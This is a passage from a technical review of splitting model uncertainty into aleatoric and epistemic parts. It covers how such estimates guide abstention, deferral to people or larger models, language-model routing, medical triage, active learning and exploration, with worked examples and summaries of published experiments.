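where τ is a threshold and λ lies between 1/2 and 1. If only the risk limit matters, λ is 1/2 and the score is half the total uncertainty, which gives the same ranking as Chow's rule. If only the regret limit matters, λ is 1 and the score is the epistemic part alone.

The proof treats each limit as a budget with a price. Answering an input uses up A + E of the risk budget and E of the regret budget. If the prices are p and q, the policy should answer when

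p(A + E) + qE ≤ 1

Rearranging gives pA + (p + q)E ≤ 1. Dividing by 2p + q makes the two weights add up to 1, with an epistemic weight of λ = (p + q)/(2p + q). Epistemic uncertainty counts toward both limits and aleatoric uncertainty toward only one, so the epistemic weight is never smaller than the aleatoric weight. No pair of limits therefore makes aleatoric uncertainty alone the ideal score.

For the noisy input, the score is 0.40 − 0.38λ, and for the unfamiliar input it is 0.10 + 0.10λ. The two scores are equal when λ = 0.625.

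| λ | Score of the noisy input | Score of the unfamiliar input | Rejected first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.210 | 0.150 | Noisy |
| 0.625 | 0.1625 | 0.1625 | Tie |
| 0.75 | 0.115 | 0.175 | Unfamiliar |
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.200 | Unfamiliar |

The noisy and unfamiliar inputs tie when the weight on regret is two-thirds of the weight on risk. A policy rejects the noisy input first if its relative weight on regret is lower than that, and the unfamiliar input first if it is higher.

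The same family of scores is ideal if the policy must reach a required coverage while minimising either risk within a regret limit or regret within a risk limit. The theorem assumes that inputs rarely have exactly the same score. This assumption fails when answers are scored only as right or wrong, because the regret is zero for every input on which the model picks the best class. The ideal policy may then have to choose at random which of the tied inputs to answer.

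The theorem is a surprisingly good argument for a single score. Once developers have fixed λ, the policy needs only that score and one threshold, and setting a separate limit for each kind of uncertainty can't improve on this. Computing the score may still require both estimates, and passing both to the policy is useful if the limits are likely to change. However, the score equals (1 − λ)T + (2λ − 1)E, and neither weight is negative, so if total and epistemic uncertainty rank the inputs in the same order, the score ranks them in that order for every λ. One estimate is then enough for any pair of limits.

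### A test with repeated human labels

Paplhám and colleagues measured how often the two rankings differ in practice. Most datasets have one label per example, which isn't enough to separate noise from regret, so they used images labelled by several people and treated the spread of labels as the true probabilities. CIFAR-10H has about fifty labels for each of 10,000 small photographs. The eight real datasets in the DCIC collection cover subjects such as plankton, tree species and microscopy. APPA-REAL has photographs of faces, with several people's guesses of each person's age.

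For example, suppose 90% of people call an image a cat and a model gives "cat" a probability of 0.55. Under logarithmic loss, the noise is 0.325 nats and the regret is 0.293 nats. If only the top class is scored, the regret is zero, because the model still picks the most common label.

The team tested fourteen methods from the *probly* package, including ensembles, dropout and evidential networks, and added a fifteenth on DCIC. They ranked the methods by how well their epistemic estimates ordered the inputs, first by risk and then by regret. They rescaled the results so that a perfect ordering scored 0 and a random one scored 1, which prevents a more accurate network from ranking higher merely because it makes fewer errors.

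The two rankings of methods were almost the same, with correlations of 0.96 on CIFAR-10H and 0.92 on APPA-REAL, and a median of 0.81 across the DCIC datasets (1 means identical rankings). On CIFAR-10H, the ranking for detecting unfamiliar images was almost unrelated to the ranking for finding regret, with correlations of 0.18 when the unfamiliar images were similar in kind and 0.04 when they were very different. The ranking for choosing examples to label also differed. On DCIC, a method that measures how closely an image's features resemble the training data was the best detector of unfamiliar images on average, but came fourteenth out of fifteen at finding regret. This can happen because unusual images may be easy to label, while the model may still have gaps in what it has learned about familiar ones.

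Risk and regret gave such similar results because they ranked the images in much the same order. On CIFAR-10H, regret made up 69% of the risk and had a correlation of 0.99 with it. One likely reason is that the networks learned from a single label per image, which made them overconfident on ambiguous images, so those images produced both noise and regret. For example, if people are evenly split between two classes but the network gives one of them a probability of 0.95, the noise is 0.693 nats and the overconfidence adds 0.830 nats of regret.

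When the team trained the networks on the full spread of labels instead, the median share of risk that was regret fell from 0.59 to 0.37 on DCIC, and the correlation between risk and regret fell from 0.95 to 0.76. On Treeversity#6, one of the tree datasets, the correlation between the rankings of methods by risk and by regret fell to 0.25. Random variation between training runs doesn't fully explain this, since the regret rankings from different runs still had a correlation of 0.82.

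The true aleatoric and epistemic parts had a correlation of 0.87 when measured against human labels on CIFAR-10H. This is well above the limit of 0.45 that Mucsányi and colleagues estimated for ImageNet, so a high correlation between two estimates doesn't prove that they are inaccurate.

The most direct comparison favours a single score, total uncertainty. On CIFAR-10H with logarithmic loss, the total estimate ordered images by regret at least as well as the epistemic estimate for all fourteen methods, even though epistemic uncertainty is the ideal score for this task. The comparison is fair because both estimates came from the same networks. For an ordinary ensemble, the total scored 0.450 and the epistemic estimate 0.478 (lower is better). The gap was much wider under a loss that counts only the top class, where the total scored 0.066 and the epistemic estimate 0.347. The epistemic estimate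 for that loss is zero whenever every network picks the same class, so it can't rank those images.

### How much a second estimate adds

The theorem assumes that the policy uses the true A and E. Paplhám and colleagues defined the Pareto gap to measure how close real estimates come to this ideal. They calculated the combinations of coverage, risk and regret that the ideal policies achieve. For each one, they found the nearest combination that a method could reach with any weighted sum of its two estimates, and measured the shortfall. The Pareto gap is the average shortfall, scaled so that 0 is ideal and 1 is what a random ordering achieves.

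The table shows the median gap across methods and how much smaller it was than the gap for each method's best single estimate (aleatoric, epistemic or total). The networks learned from the full spread of labels, except on CIFAR-10H.

| Dataset | Regret as share of risk | Correlation of risk and regret | Pareto gap with both estimates | Reduction from using both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.27 | 6% |
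| Treeversity#1 | 0.56 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 3% |
| APPA-REAL | 0.35 | 0.69 | 0.27 | 3% |
| Pig | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 4% |
| Treeversity#6 | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 9% |
| QualityMRI | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 38% |

Where risk and regret rank images similarly, even perfect separate estimates could add little, so a small reduction in the gap isn't evidence against them. Pig and Treeversity#6 are more informative because the two rankings differ substantially, so separate estimates could help. Combining them narrowed the gap by only 4% on Pig and 9% on Treeversity#6, and both gaps remained large. Some methods did better, narrowing the gap by up to 22% on Treeversity#6. These figures may also overstate the benefit of combining estimates, because the team chose the weights on the test images. A weighted sum chosen that way can never do worse than a single estimate if the single estimates are among the options.

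QualityMRI appears to be an exception, with a reduction of 38%. Risk and regret also differ most on this dataset, so theory predicts the largest benefit there. But the dataset is very small, and the regret rankings from different training runs had a correlation of only 0.02. The result is a good reason to collect more data of this kind, but it is too unstable to settle the question.

A handful of human labels gives only a rough estimate of the true probabilities, and some of the measured regret may come from that error. The measured regret also includes mistakes caused by an unsuitable network or incomplete training, which more data might not correct. The team used one network design per dataset, with three training runs for most datasets and five for APPA-REAL. The DCIC medians leave out three of the eight datasets because their regret rankings varied too much between runs. A developer whose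 data has only one label per example can't repeat the test to choose λ.

### Matching the score to the loss

A developer who uses only one score still has to decide how to measure total uncertainty. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025) prove in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* that the measure should use the same loss as the task. They take a policy's average loss on the inputs it answers, then average that over all levels of coverage. With three inputs, for example, the policy first answers one, then two, then all three. The first input counts fully in the first average, as half of the second and as a third of the last, so its total weight is 1.83. The second input has a weight of 0.83 and the third 0.33. The input with the lowest expected loss should therefore come first, and total uncertainty estimates that expected loss when it is defined with the task's loss.

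In the earlier example of two patients, a mismatched uncertainty measure leads to the worse choice. One patient has two equally likely diagnoses, and the other has five possible diagnoses, the most likely with a probability of 0.6. If the model can diagnose only one patient, it should choose the second, for whom it will be wrong 40% of the time rather than 50%. But the second patient has the higher uncertainty under both entropy and the measure based on the Brier score, a squared-error loss for probabilities, so either measure would lead the model to diagnose the first patient instead. Splitting the entropy into two parts would not reliably correct this, because the problem lies in the loss that defines entropy.

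Hofman and colleagues tested the principle with a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, that predicts the type of tree cover on a piece of land. They ranked its predictions by three measures of total uncertainty, based on logarithmic loss, the Brier score and whether the top class is right. Each measure worked best for the loss it was based on, and the difference was largest when only the top class counted. All three measures came from the same model, so the comparison is fair. They also warn that ranking by only the aleatoric or only the epistemic part can be misleading when a policy's goal is to reduce losses.

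The choice of measure doesn't always matter. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier point out in *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) that with two classes, all three measures of total uncertainty rank inputs identically. They also found little difference on CIFAR-10, where the model is usually unsure between only a few classes. The proof also assumes that the model's beliefs are accurate enough to put its expected losses in the right order.

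The results on CIFAR-10H suggest that the choice of loss can matter more than the choice between risk and regret. Under logarithmic loss, ranking the methods by risk or by regret gave nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.96. Regret rankings under different losses had correlations of only 0.25 to 0.44. For example, evidential networks ranked first of the fourteen methods at finding regret under logarithmic loss, second when only the top class counted, and thirteenth under the Brier score. On DCIC, with networks trained on the full spread of labels, the rankings under logarithmic loss and the Brier score agreed more closely, with a median correlation of 0.79.

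Matching the uncertainty measure to the loss also takes much less work than adding an epistemic estimate. A developer can calculate the top-class probability, the entropy or the Brier measure from the same predictive distribution, without training another network.

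## Deciding whether to hand a case to a person or a stronger model

When a model defers, somebody else still answers, so the policy has to compare two expected losses. Write T for the model's expected loss on an input, L for the expected loss of the person or larger model that would take over, and c for the cost of deferring, such as a doctor's time. The expected loss is T if the model answers and L + c if it defers. It should therefore defer when

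T − L > c

The left side is the gain from deferral, which depends on who takes over and what they can observe. For the ideal predictor, which knows the true process but not the outcome, L equals the aleatoric part A and the gain is the epistemic part E. A party that can observe the outcome, for example by taking a biopsy, has no expected loss, so the gain is the whole of T. For most people and models, the gain equals neither E nor T, because they don't fully know the true process and may also have information the original model lacks.

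The table applies the rule to the two inputs from the section on abstaining, with a deferral cost of 0.1. The noisy input has A = 0.40 and E = 0.02, and the unfamiliar one has A = 0.10 and E = 0.20. The doctor in the last row can examine the patient, which lowers the expected loss on the noisy input to 0.20. The doctor has little experience with cases like the unfamiliar input, so the expected loss there is 0.25.

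| Who takes over | Gain on the noisy input | Gain on the unfamiliar input | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who knows the process | 0.02 | 0.20 | Unfamiliar only |
| Someone who observes the outcome | 0.42 | 0.30 | Both |
| A doctor with gaps | 0.22 | 0.05 | Noisy only |

A policy that defers when epistemic uncertainty exceeds 0.1 makes the right choice in the first row. In the second row it wrongly keeps the noisy input, which would gain more from being handed over, and in the third it hands over the wrong case. The second row may explain why Mukherjee and colleagues gained most from correcting concepts with high aleatoric estimates, since supplying the true value removes both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. The third row is possible because a doctor who can talk to the patient may be able to resolve what is noise to a model that sees only a scan, as in Hüllermeier and Waegeman's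 example of a second measurement.

### When the small model's confidence is enough

A cascade runs a small model first and calls a larger one only on some inputs. Many cascades use the small model's top-class probability to decide which ones. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) works out when this is good enough. For answers that are simply right or wrong, the best rule defers when the large model's chance of being right exceeds the small model's by more than a set amount. Deferring the inputs with the lowest small-model chance of being right works equally well if ranking inputs from lowest to highest on that chance also ranks them from largest to smallest gain from deferring. This holds, for instance, when the large model is equally reliable on every input.

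This fails for the three hypothetical images in the next table. The large model specializes in dogs, and the last image has a random label from 100 classes.

| Image | Small model is right | Large model is right | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.35 |
| Other object | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.30 |
| Random label | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |

A confidence rule sends the dog last, although it is the only image on which the large model helps.

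Jitkrittum and colleagues tested three such failures on image classifiers. In the specialist test, they trained the large model on photographs from 119 dog classes and as little as 2% of the other photographs. In the noise test, they gave random labels to the training images of 10 or 25 classes out of 100. In the distribution-shift test, 50 or 75 of the 100 classes had 50 training images each instead of 500, but the test images covered all classes equally. Deferring based on confidence did worse than learned deferral rules in all three tests, though it was highly competitive when the large model was a generalist or there was no shift.

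The learned rules use a very small network to predict, from all the small model's class probabilities, how much the large model would help. In one version, the training target is 1 if only the large model is right, −1 if only the small model is right, and 0 otherwise. The network can learn to send dogs to the dog specialist and not to send images that neither model can classify. The comparison with confidence is fair because both rules use the same small model. Neither rule uses an epistemic estimate. A good estimate might have fixed the problem with noisy labels, but not the problem with the specialist, because the small model's epistemic uncertainty about an image doesn't indicate whether the large model can classify it.

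Learned rules have weaknesses too. When the large model had been trained on 8% of the non-dog photographs, its advantage was harder to predict, and one learned rule fitted its training data well but failed on new images. Learned rules also add little if the large model's probabilities are the true ones. Predicting the large model's confidence then means predicting the true probabilities, which the small model is already trained to do, so a learned rule needs new information to do better.

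### Deferring on the epistemic part

Peale, Devic and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Routing via Uncertainty Decomposition*, get this information from several people's labels for each example. Suppose a model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 for a whole group of images. If people are evenly split on every image, the loss is all noise and a better model would not help. If they unanimously call half the images cats and the other half dogs, a better model could remove all of it. The router sorts examples into groups, estimates A and E for each group, and chooses the action with the lowest cost:

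answer: A + E

defer: A + c

abstain: b

Here b is a fixed penalty for abstaining. If c is 0.1 and b is 0.35, the costs of answering, deferring and abstaining are 0.42, 0.50 and 0.35 on the noisy input, so the router should abstain. On the unfamiliar input they are 0.30, 0.20 and 0.35, so it should defer. One weighted score was enough to choose between answering and abstaining, but it is not enough to choose among three actions. An input with A = 0.38 and E = 0.04 has the same total as one with A = 0.10 and E = 0.32, but the router should abstain on the first and defer on the second.

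Peale and colleagues prove that the router does nearly as well as the best router that sees only the small model's prediction. Its average cost is at most 0.05 higher than that router's if losses are at most 1 and the estimated spread of true probabilities in each group is within 0.05 of the real one on a standard measure of distance. The same stored estimates work for any deferral cost and a wide range of losses.

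Their experiments compare the epistemic estimate with a single score. Deferring on the epistemic estimate clearly beat deferring on total uncertainty on synthetic data in which noise and ignorance varied separately. The comparison was fair because the total came from a calibrated version of the same model. The advantage mostly disappeared on three real datasets, CIFAR-10H and two collections of sentence pairs, SNLI and ChaosNLI. Before the team calibrated the small model, the router looked much better than total uncertainty, so a developer who used raw confidence as the baseline would have credited the split with an improvement that calibration alone provides.

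These results count against separate estimates because the stronger party in the experiments was the distribution of human labels, which by definition matches the true process. In theory, the epistemic estimate should help most in that case. However, the router grouped inputs by predicted class and ten levels of confidence, so it had to treat inputs in the same group alike even if their noise differed. In another synthetic example, ten groups based on the input itself allowed better decisions than thirty based on the model's predictions. Peale and colleagues suspect that the training process or the grouping, rather than the data, made the two kinds of loss so hard to separate.

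They also trained a conventional router to predict the epistemic part of the loss directly. It matched or beat their method on some datasets when the loss stayed fixed, but did worse when they changed the loss without retraining it. On SNLI, choosing among all three actions led to a lower loss than choosing between two. But every version in that test used the team's own estimates, and none was a three-action router with a single score. The test therefore supports adding a third action more than it supports separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

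### Routing between language models

Developers of language-model products use routers to keep easy queries on cheaper models. Peale and colleagues observe that papers on these routers rarely separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Single scores have done well. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) passed queries from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to a 70-billion-parameter one. On all five datasets tested, which included programming and mathematics, calibrated confidence gave better results than either uncalibrated confidence or a trained router from the RouteLLM project. *Can Confidence Estimates Decide When Chain-of-Thought Is Necessary for LLMs?* (2025) cites a similar 2024 finding by Ramirez and colleagues that simple confidence measures can route harder queries effectively compared with trained routers.

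A confidence score is useless for routing if it barely varies. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) measured the small model's average per-token entropy over an answer and found it close to zero in three of four model families. The study's alternative is semantic entropy, a measure of how much five sampled answers differ in meaning. This is also a single number, so fixing a poor score doesn't necessarily require separate epistemic and aleatoric estimates.

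*Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) found large differences between models that graded students' work. Gemini Lite had the most room for improvement, but its confidence hardly varied, so the cascade saved money without closing the accuracy gap. Claude Haiku's confidence was informative enough that its cascade matched the large model's accuracy at close to the small model's cost.

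In unfamiliar domains, uncertainty about a query's meaning can be a poor guide to which queries to hand off. *SeLMRoute* (2026) describes a router that characterises a query's meaning and then predicts which language model will answer it best. In domains absent from the router's training data, setting aside the 3% of queries whose meaning it was least sure of raised accuracy only from 65.32% to 65.38%. The study's explanation is that a router can understand a query well and still have little evidence about how each model performs on similar queries. An uncertainty score for the query does not measure this epistemic uncertainty about the models' abilities.

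*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) splits a language model's uncertainty into two estimates. It uses the variation among one model's repeated answers to estimate aleatoric uncertainty, and differences in meaning between several models' answers to estimate epistemic uncertainty. The epistemic estimate flagged answers that were confident but wrong. However, the study tested abstention, not routing. A router that has to run several small models on every query could lose much of the saving that justified it.

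*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), a doctoral thesis, argues that the distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is becoming less useful for language agents and that developers should focus on reducing uncertainty instead of classifying it. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that handing over a case can help most before an agent takes an irreversible step, so an uncertainty score that rises early may be more useful than a slightly more accurate one that rises late.

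### Estimating what a person will get right

Learning to defer is a field of machine learning that trains systems to decide which cases a particular expert should handle. In *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) study a rule that compares the model's confidence with an estimate of the person's chance of being right. They prove that a calibrated estimate leads to the best decisions only if it is detailed enough to identify the cases where the person is better. More specialised expertise requires a more detailed estimate, and a system that could fully predict an expert's strengths might no longer need the expert.

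The opposite problem arises when the person knows something the system cannot observe. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time on patients with a certain scan. A doctor is right 95% of the time on the half whose history the doctor knows and 55% of the time on the rest, or 75% on average. A system that has only the scan will never defer, because the doctor's average is lower than the model's. Deferring on the patients the doctor knows would raise accuracy from 80% to 87.5%. Splitting the model's uncertainty would not help, because the missing information is about which patients the doctor knows.

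Some recent methods base deferral on which labels are in doubt. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) recommends deferring when the labels are ambiguous in a way that favours the expert, which is not true of every ambiguous case. In *No Need for Learning to Defer?*, Bary, Macq and Petit (2025) start from a prediction set, a short list of labels that includes the right one with a chosen probability, and send the case to the expert best at telling those labels apart. On small photographs and images of skin lesions, this method needed up to 91.3% fewer training labels per expert than existing methods, with similar accuracy when data were scarce. A dermatologist who is good at distinguishing moles from melanomas should see a case that could be either, whether the model's uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic.

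Experts' accuracy and availability can also change after deployment. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a system that learns how accurate a language model is from human feedback that arrives late and for only some cases. The experts it relies on may also be busy. If a queue raises the penalty for deferring from 0.1 to 0.25, the system should stop handing over the unfamiliar input, even to someone who knows the true process.

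### Evidence from medicine

In *Uncertainty-Aware Explainable AI for Pancreatic Cysts*, Aktas, Durak and colleagues (2026) compared epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty with their sum, a fair baseline, for choosing which cases to send to a radiologist. Their model classified 170 cysts as high or low risk and was right on 67.1%. Total uncertainty gave the most reliable trade-off between accuracy and the share of cases the model kept. On the half of cases with the lowest total uncertainty, the model was right on 77.3%. Weighting the two estimates separately added almost nothing. The best weighting raised accuracy to 78.3%, about one more correct case in 85, and the team appears to have chosen the weights on the same cases.

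No radiologist assessed the deferred cases, so the study measured the model's accuracy on the easier half, not the team's accuracy. The reported figures imply that the model was right on about 57% of the deferred cases, so deferral would improve joint accuracy only if radiologists did better than that on the same difficult cysts. *Vision transformer-based uncertainty quantification for triaging skin lesions* simulated referral with a single score. When 10% of cases were referred, accuracy rose from 92.4% on all cases to 95.1% on the rest, which implies that the model was right on about 68% of the referred cases.

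*Embracing the uncertainty in human–machine collaboration to support clinical decision-making*, a study of mental-health conditions, measured the combined performance of people and a model. It referred cases to people when the model's uncertainty was high relative to human uncertainty. This improved the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, by 5.5%, compared with 3% for a simpler strategy. The 5.5% is probably optimistic because it assumes that the system already knows how much people disagree about each case. Even so, the second number that helped was a measure of human uncertainty, as the deferral rule would suggest.

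Showing people a model's uncertainty has had mixed results in experiments. *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (2023) found in two large preregistered experiments that people were more accurate when they saw good uncertainty estimates with the model's prediction than when they saw the prediction alone. In a skin-cancer screening task, *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) found that people adjusted their reliance on the model when calibrated uncertainty was shown as a frequency, such as 8 cases in 10, but that calibration alone was not enough. Nalisnick and colleagues cite one study in which people did better with deliberately skewed confidence scores and another in which the scores helped whether or not they were calibrated. One explanation they discuss is that scores need to be calibrated relative to the person's own confidence, because the person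 has information the model lacks.

None of these experiments tested whether clinicians make better decisions when they see separate aleatoric and epistemic estimates instead of one number. *Implicit versus explicit Bayesian priors for epistemic uncertainty estimation* argues that clinicians need an epistemic estimate for each patient to know when to consult someone else, but warns that common approximations do not guarantee that these estimates reflect the evidence. The advice to show clinicians both numbers is therefore based mainly on theory.

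### Who should decide ambiguous cases

Some researchers argue that a system should not escalate ambiguous cases because nobody can resolve them. Others argue that it should, because a person ought to be responsible for the choice. These claims don't necessarily conflict, since the first is about accuracy and the second is about who has the authority to decide.

The claim about accuracy is correct when the person has the same information as the model, and it can even understate the problem. Peale and colleagues treat an expert's opinion as one random draw from the range of opinions people hold. If 60% of people would label a comment acceptable and 40% would not, a model that always picks the majority view agrees with the next person 60% of the time. A randomly chosen expert agrees only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), and a majority vote of three experts about 53%. The claim fails when the person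 knows more than the model, as in the online moderation example that Nalisnick and colleagues mention, where ambiguous posts go to people who understand the cultural context. *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (2024) reports a broader view among researchers that greater uncertainty is more reason to keep a person involved, because people can draw on experience and intuition. This is still a claim about accuracy, which developers can test by comparing people's answers with the model's on the same cases.

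The claim about authority does not depend on the person being more accurate. If two treatments have equally good expected results but different side effects, the patient should choose between them because the patient will live with the result. A policy can represent this by adding a value v for having a person decide:

T − L + v > c

If the noisy input would go to someone who knows the true process, T − L is 0.02 and c is 0.1, so the policy should defer when v is above 0.08. No uncertainty estimate can determine how large v should be, because that is an ethical or legal question.

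*Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) argues that people should weigh an AI system's output as one piece of evidence among others, even when the system is more accurate than human experts. This would keep them thinking about the problem and help them retain their expertise, so the paper's case for human oversight is not purely moral. The benefit comes from practice on many cases over time, so it could justify sending people some easy cases as well as ambiguous ones.

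If a person should make the ambiguous choices, separate estimates can help decide who receives a case. A hospital might send a scan to a specialist when epistemic uncertainty is high, and discuss the decision with the patient when aleatoric uncertainty is high. However, the aleatoric estimate doesn't distinguish between kinds of ambiguity. It may be equally high for a blurred photograph, which calls for a better camera, and for a comment that people judge differently because they disagree about what a website should allow.

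## Deciding what to explore and which data to collect

When a system hands a case to a person, the person's answer can also serve as a new training example. Some policies choose their observations mainly for what they will learn from them. A laboratory that picks which thousand of its million unlabelled images an expert should examine is doing active learning. A robot deciding which corridor to explore next faces the problem of exploration in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards by trial and error.

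The standard argument for estimating epistemic uncertainty separately is that it helps decide which data to gather, because new data can't remove noise. The argument holds up fairly well for exploration, where an agent may observe the same noisy thing repeatedly. Experiments on active learning support it much less.

### The noisy-TV problem

Suppose a developer rewards a robot for going wherever its predictions are most uncertain. One room contains a television that switches to a random channel every second. The robot can never predict the next picture, so it stays in front of the screen and stops exploring. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues, 2025) traces this "noisy TV" thought experiment to a 2018 paper by Burda and colleagues.

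An agent that always reads the sensor with the larger total variance can get stuck on a noisy one. For example, an agent might want to learn the average reading of each of two sensors, one with a noise variance of 4 and the other 0.1, starting with an epistemic variance of 1 about each average. It reads the noisy sensor first because that sensor's total variance is 5, compared with 1.1 for the quiet one. After 1,000 readings, its epistemic variance about the noisy sensor is only 0.004, but the total is still 4.004, so it never reads the quiet sensor.

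An agent that follows epistemic variance avoids the trap. One reading of the noisy sensor lowers the epistemic variance there to 0.8, so the agent reads the quiet sensor next, which lowers the variance there to 0.09. It then returns to the noisy sensor for about 40 readings, because each one lowers the variance so little. This is sensible if the agent must estimate both averages equally accurately, but it is a slow way to learn.

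### What one observation is worth

The usual epistemic score in active learning is BALD, short for Bayesian active learning by disagreement. It is the epistemic part of the entropy split, the mutual information between an input's label and the unknown process θ. The input with the highest BALD score is the best one to label if the aim is to learn as much as possible about θ from a single label.

For numerical outcomes with Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise, the information gained has a simple formula. Suppose the agent's belief about an average is Gaussian with variance E, and one reading adds noise of variance A. After the reading, the variance of the belief is EA/(E + A). The entropy of a Gaussian is half the logarithm of its variance plus a constant, so the entropy falls by

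½ ln(1 + E/A)

The table applies this to three sensors about which the agent is equally ignorant.

| Noise variance | Total variance | Epistemic variance before | Epistemic variance after one reading | Information gained (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.09 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 11 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.05 |

Ranking the sensors by total variance reverses their correct order, and epistemic variance alone can't rank them. A policy needs both the epistemic and aleatoric estimates to identify the quietest sensor as the best one to read. The noisiest sensor would need 100 readings to provide as much information as one reading of the quietest.

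In a regression example by Paplhám and colleagues, BALD takes this same form. So whether a data-gathering policy needs one estimate or two depends partly on how the developer measures epistemic uncertainty. Mutual information already accounts for noise, but a policy that uses epistemic variance has to divide it by aleatoric variance to do the same. Dividing is risky because an aleatoric estimate close to zero makes the score very large. If the model estimates the noise variance of the quietest sensor as 0.001 instead of 0.1, the score rises from 1.20 to 3.45.

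BALD rewards information about the model's parameters, whether or not that information improves the predictions that matter. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* therefore describes it as useful but not ideal when the goal is accurate prediction. BALD can also overvalue a batch of similar inputs. One toss of a coin that either always or never lands heads gives 0.693 nats of information, but two tosses together also give only 0.693, because the second reveals nothing new.

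Expected error reduction measures the improvement in predictions directly. Let R(D) be the average risk, over all future inputs, of a model trained on the data D. The score of an input x is

EER(x) = R(D) − E_y[R(D ∪ {(x, y)})]

where the average runs over the possible labels y. No label changes the noise in future outcomes, so the noise cancels and the score equals the expected fall in average regret.

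BALD and expected error reduction can disagree sharply. Suppose a clinic wants to predict who will respond to a new drug and measures its loss by squared error. Patients of a common type make up 99% of future cases, and their response rate could be anything from 0 to 1. Patients of a rare type make up the other 1%, and either all of them respond or none do.

| | Common patient | Rare patient |
|---|---|---|
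| BALD score (nats) | 0.193 | 0.693 |
| Regret per patient now | 0.083 | 0.250 |
| Expected regret per patient after one label | 0.056 | 0 |
| Expected error reduction over all patients | 0.0275 | 0.0025 |

Testing a common patient improves the clinic's average prediction eleven times as much as testing a rare one, but BALD and current regret both favour testing the rare one. If a mistake about a rare patient were far more serious, the loss function should reflect that, and testing the rare patient could then be the better choice.

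Expected error reduction is rarely practical for neural networks. With 50,000 unlabelled images and ten classes, an exact calculation would require retraining the model 500,000 times to choose one image to label, as well as knowing the true label probabilities. Developers therefore approximate it or use a score that needs less computation, such as BALD.

### Weighing information against lost reward

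An exploring agent also gives up reward whenever it tries a poor option, as the two-toss game showed. Information-directed sampling weighs this loss against what the agent would learn. Johannes Kirschner and Andreas Krause developed a version in 2018 for problems where some actions have noisier results than others. Nikolay Nikolov and colleagues adapted it to deep reinforcement learning in 2019. They used an ensemble's disagreement as the epistemic estimate and derived the noise estimate from a network that predicts the whole distribution of future rewards.

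For each action a, the algorithm needs an estimated average reward μ(a), an epistemic standard deviation σ(a) and a noise variance ρ²(a). It first calculates a cautious estimate of how much reward the action might lose compared with the best alternative:

Δ(a) = max_b[μ(b) + λσ(b)] − [μ(a) − λσ(a)]

Here λ sets how cautious the estimate is. The algorithm then calculates the information gained,

I(a) = ½ ln(1 + σ²(a)/ρ²(a))

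and takes the action with the lowest value of Δ(a)²/I(a). After seeing the reward, it updates its estimates and repeats the calculation. The table gives an example with λ = 1.

| Option | Average reward | Epistemic variance | Noise variance | Possible loss Δ | Information I | Δ²/I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 2.0 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.005 | 72 |
| Unknown, quiet | 1.5 | 1 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 1.20 | 3.3 |
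| Unknown, noisy | 1.5 | 1 | 10 | 2.0 | 0.048 | 84 |

The algorithm tries the quiet unknown option. If that option were unavailable, it would choose the familiar one, because a single trial of the noisy option provides too little information to justify the possible loss. A common alternative scores each option by its average plus one epistemic standard deviation and picks the highest. Both unknown options score 2.5, so the scores don't show which is the better experiment.

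### Experiments with learning agents

A reinforcement-learning agent usually predicts its return, the total reward it will collect from now on. In 2019 Clements and colleagues proposed a way to split the variance of this prediction, which Carrasco-Davis and colleagues describe and build on. Several networks each predict quantiles of the return, such as a low, a middle and a high value. Suppose one network predicts 2, 4 and 6, and another predicts 4, 6 and 8. Averaging the two predictions at each quantile gives 3, 5 and 7. The variance of these averages, 2.67, is the aleatoric estimate. The variance between the two networks' predictions is 1 at each quantile, and this is the epistemic estimate. The total variance is 3.67. Clements and colleagues used two networks, but later work used larger ensembles.

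Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, added estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty to DQN, a widely used agent that predicts the return of each action. They built four versions, based on dropout, ensembles, evidential networks and deep kernel learning, which applies a classical statistical model to a network's features. They then compared Thompson sampling with an alternative way of choosing actions. In Thompson sampling, the agent draws one plausible set of predictions from its epistemic distribution and takes the action that looks best under it. In the alternative, it draws a random return from the aleatoric distribution.

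Charpentier and colleagues expected Thompson sampling to learn in fewer steps than exploration driven by aleatoric uncertainty, because its randomness fades as the agent gains experience, while randomness from noise does not. Comparing the two can show that aleatoric uncertainty is a bad guide to exploration. It provides little evidence on whether an agent needs separate estimates, because none of their action rules uses total uncertainty, which would have been the fair single-score baseline.

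Carrasco-Davis and colleagues studied which past experiences an agent should learn from. Many agents store their experiences and train on them repeatedly, which is called experience replay. Prioritised replay favours experiences with a large temporal-difference error, the gap between the return the agent predicted and the return implied by what happened next. This error includes noise, so the agent can keep replaying experiences after it has learned all it can from them.

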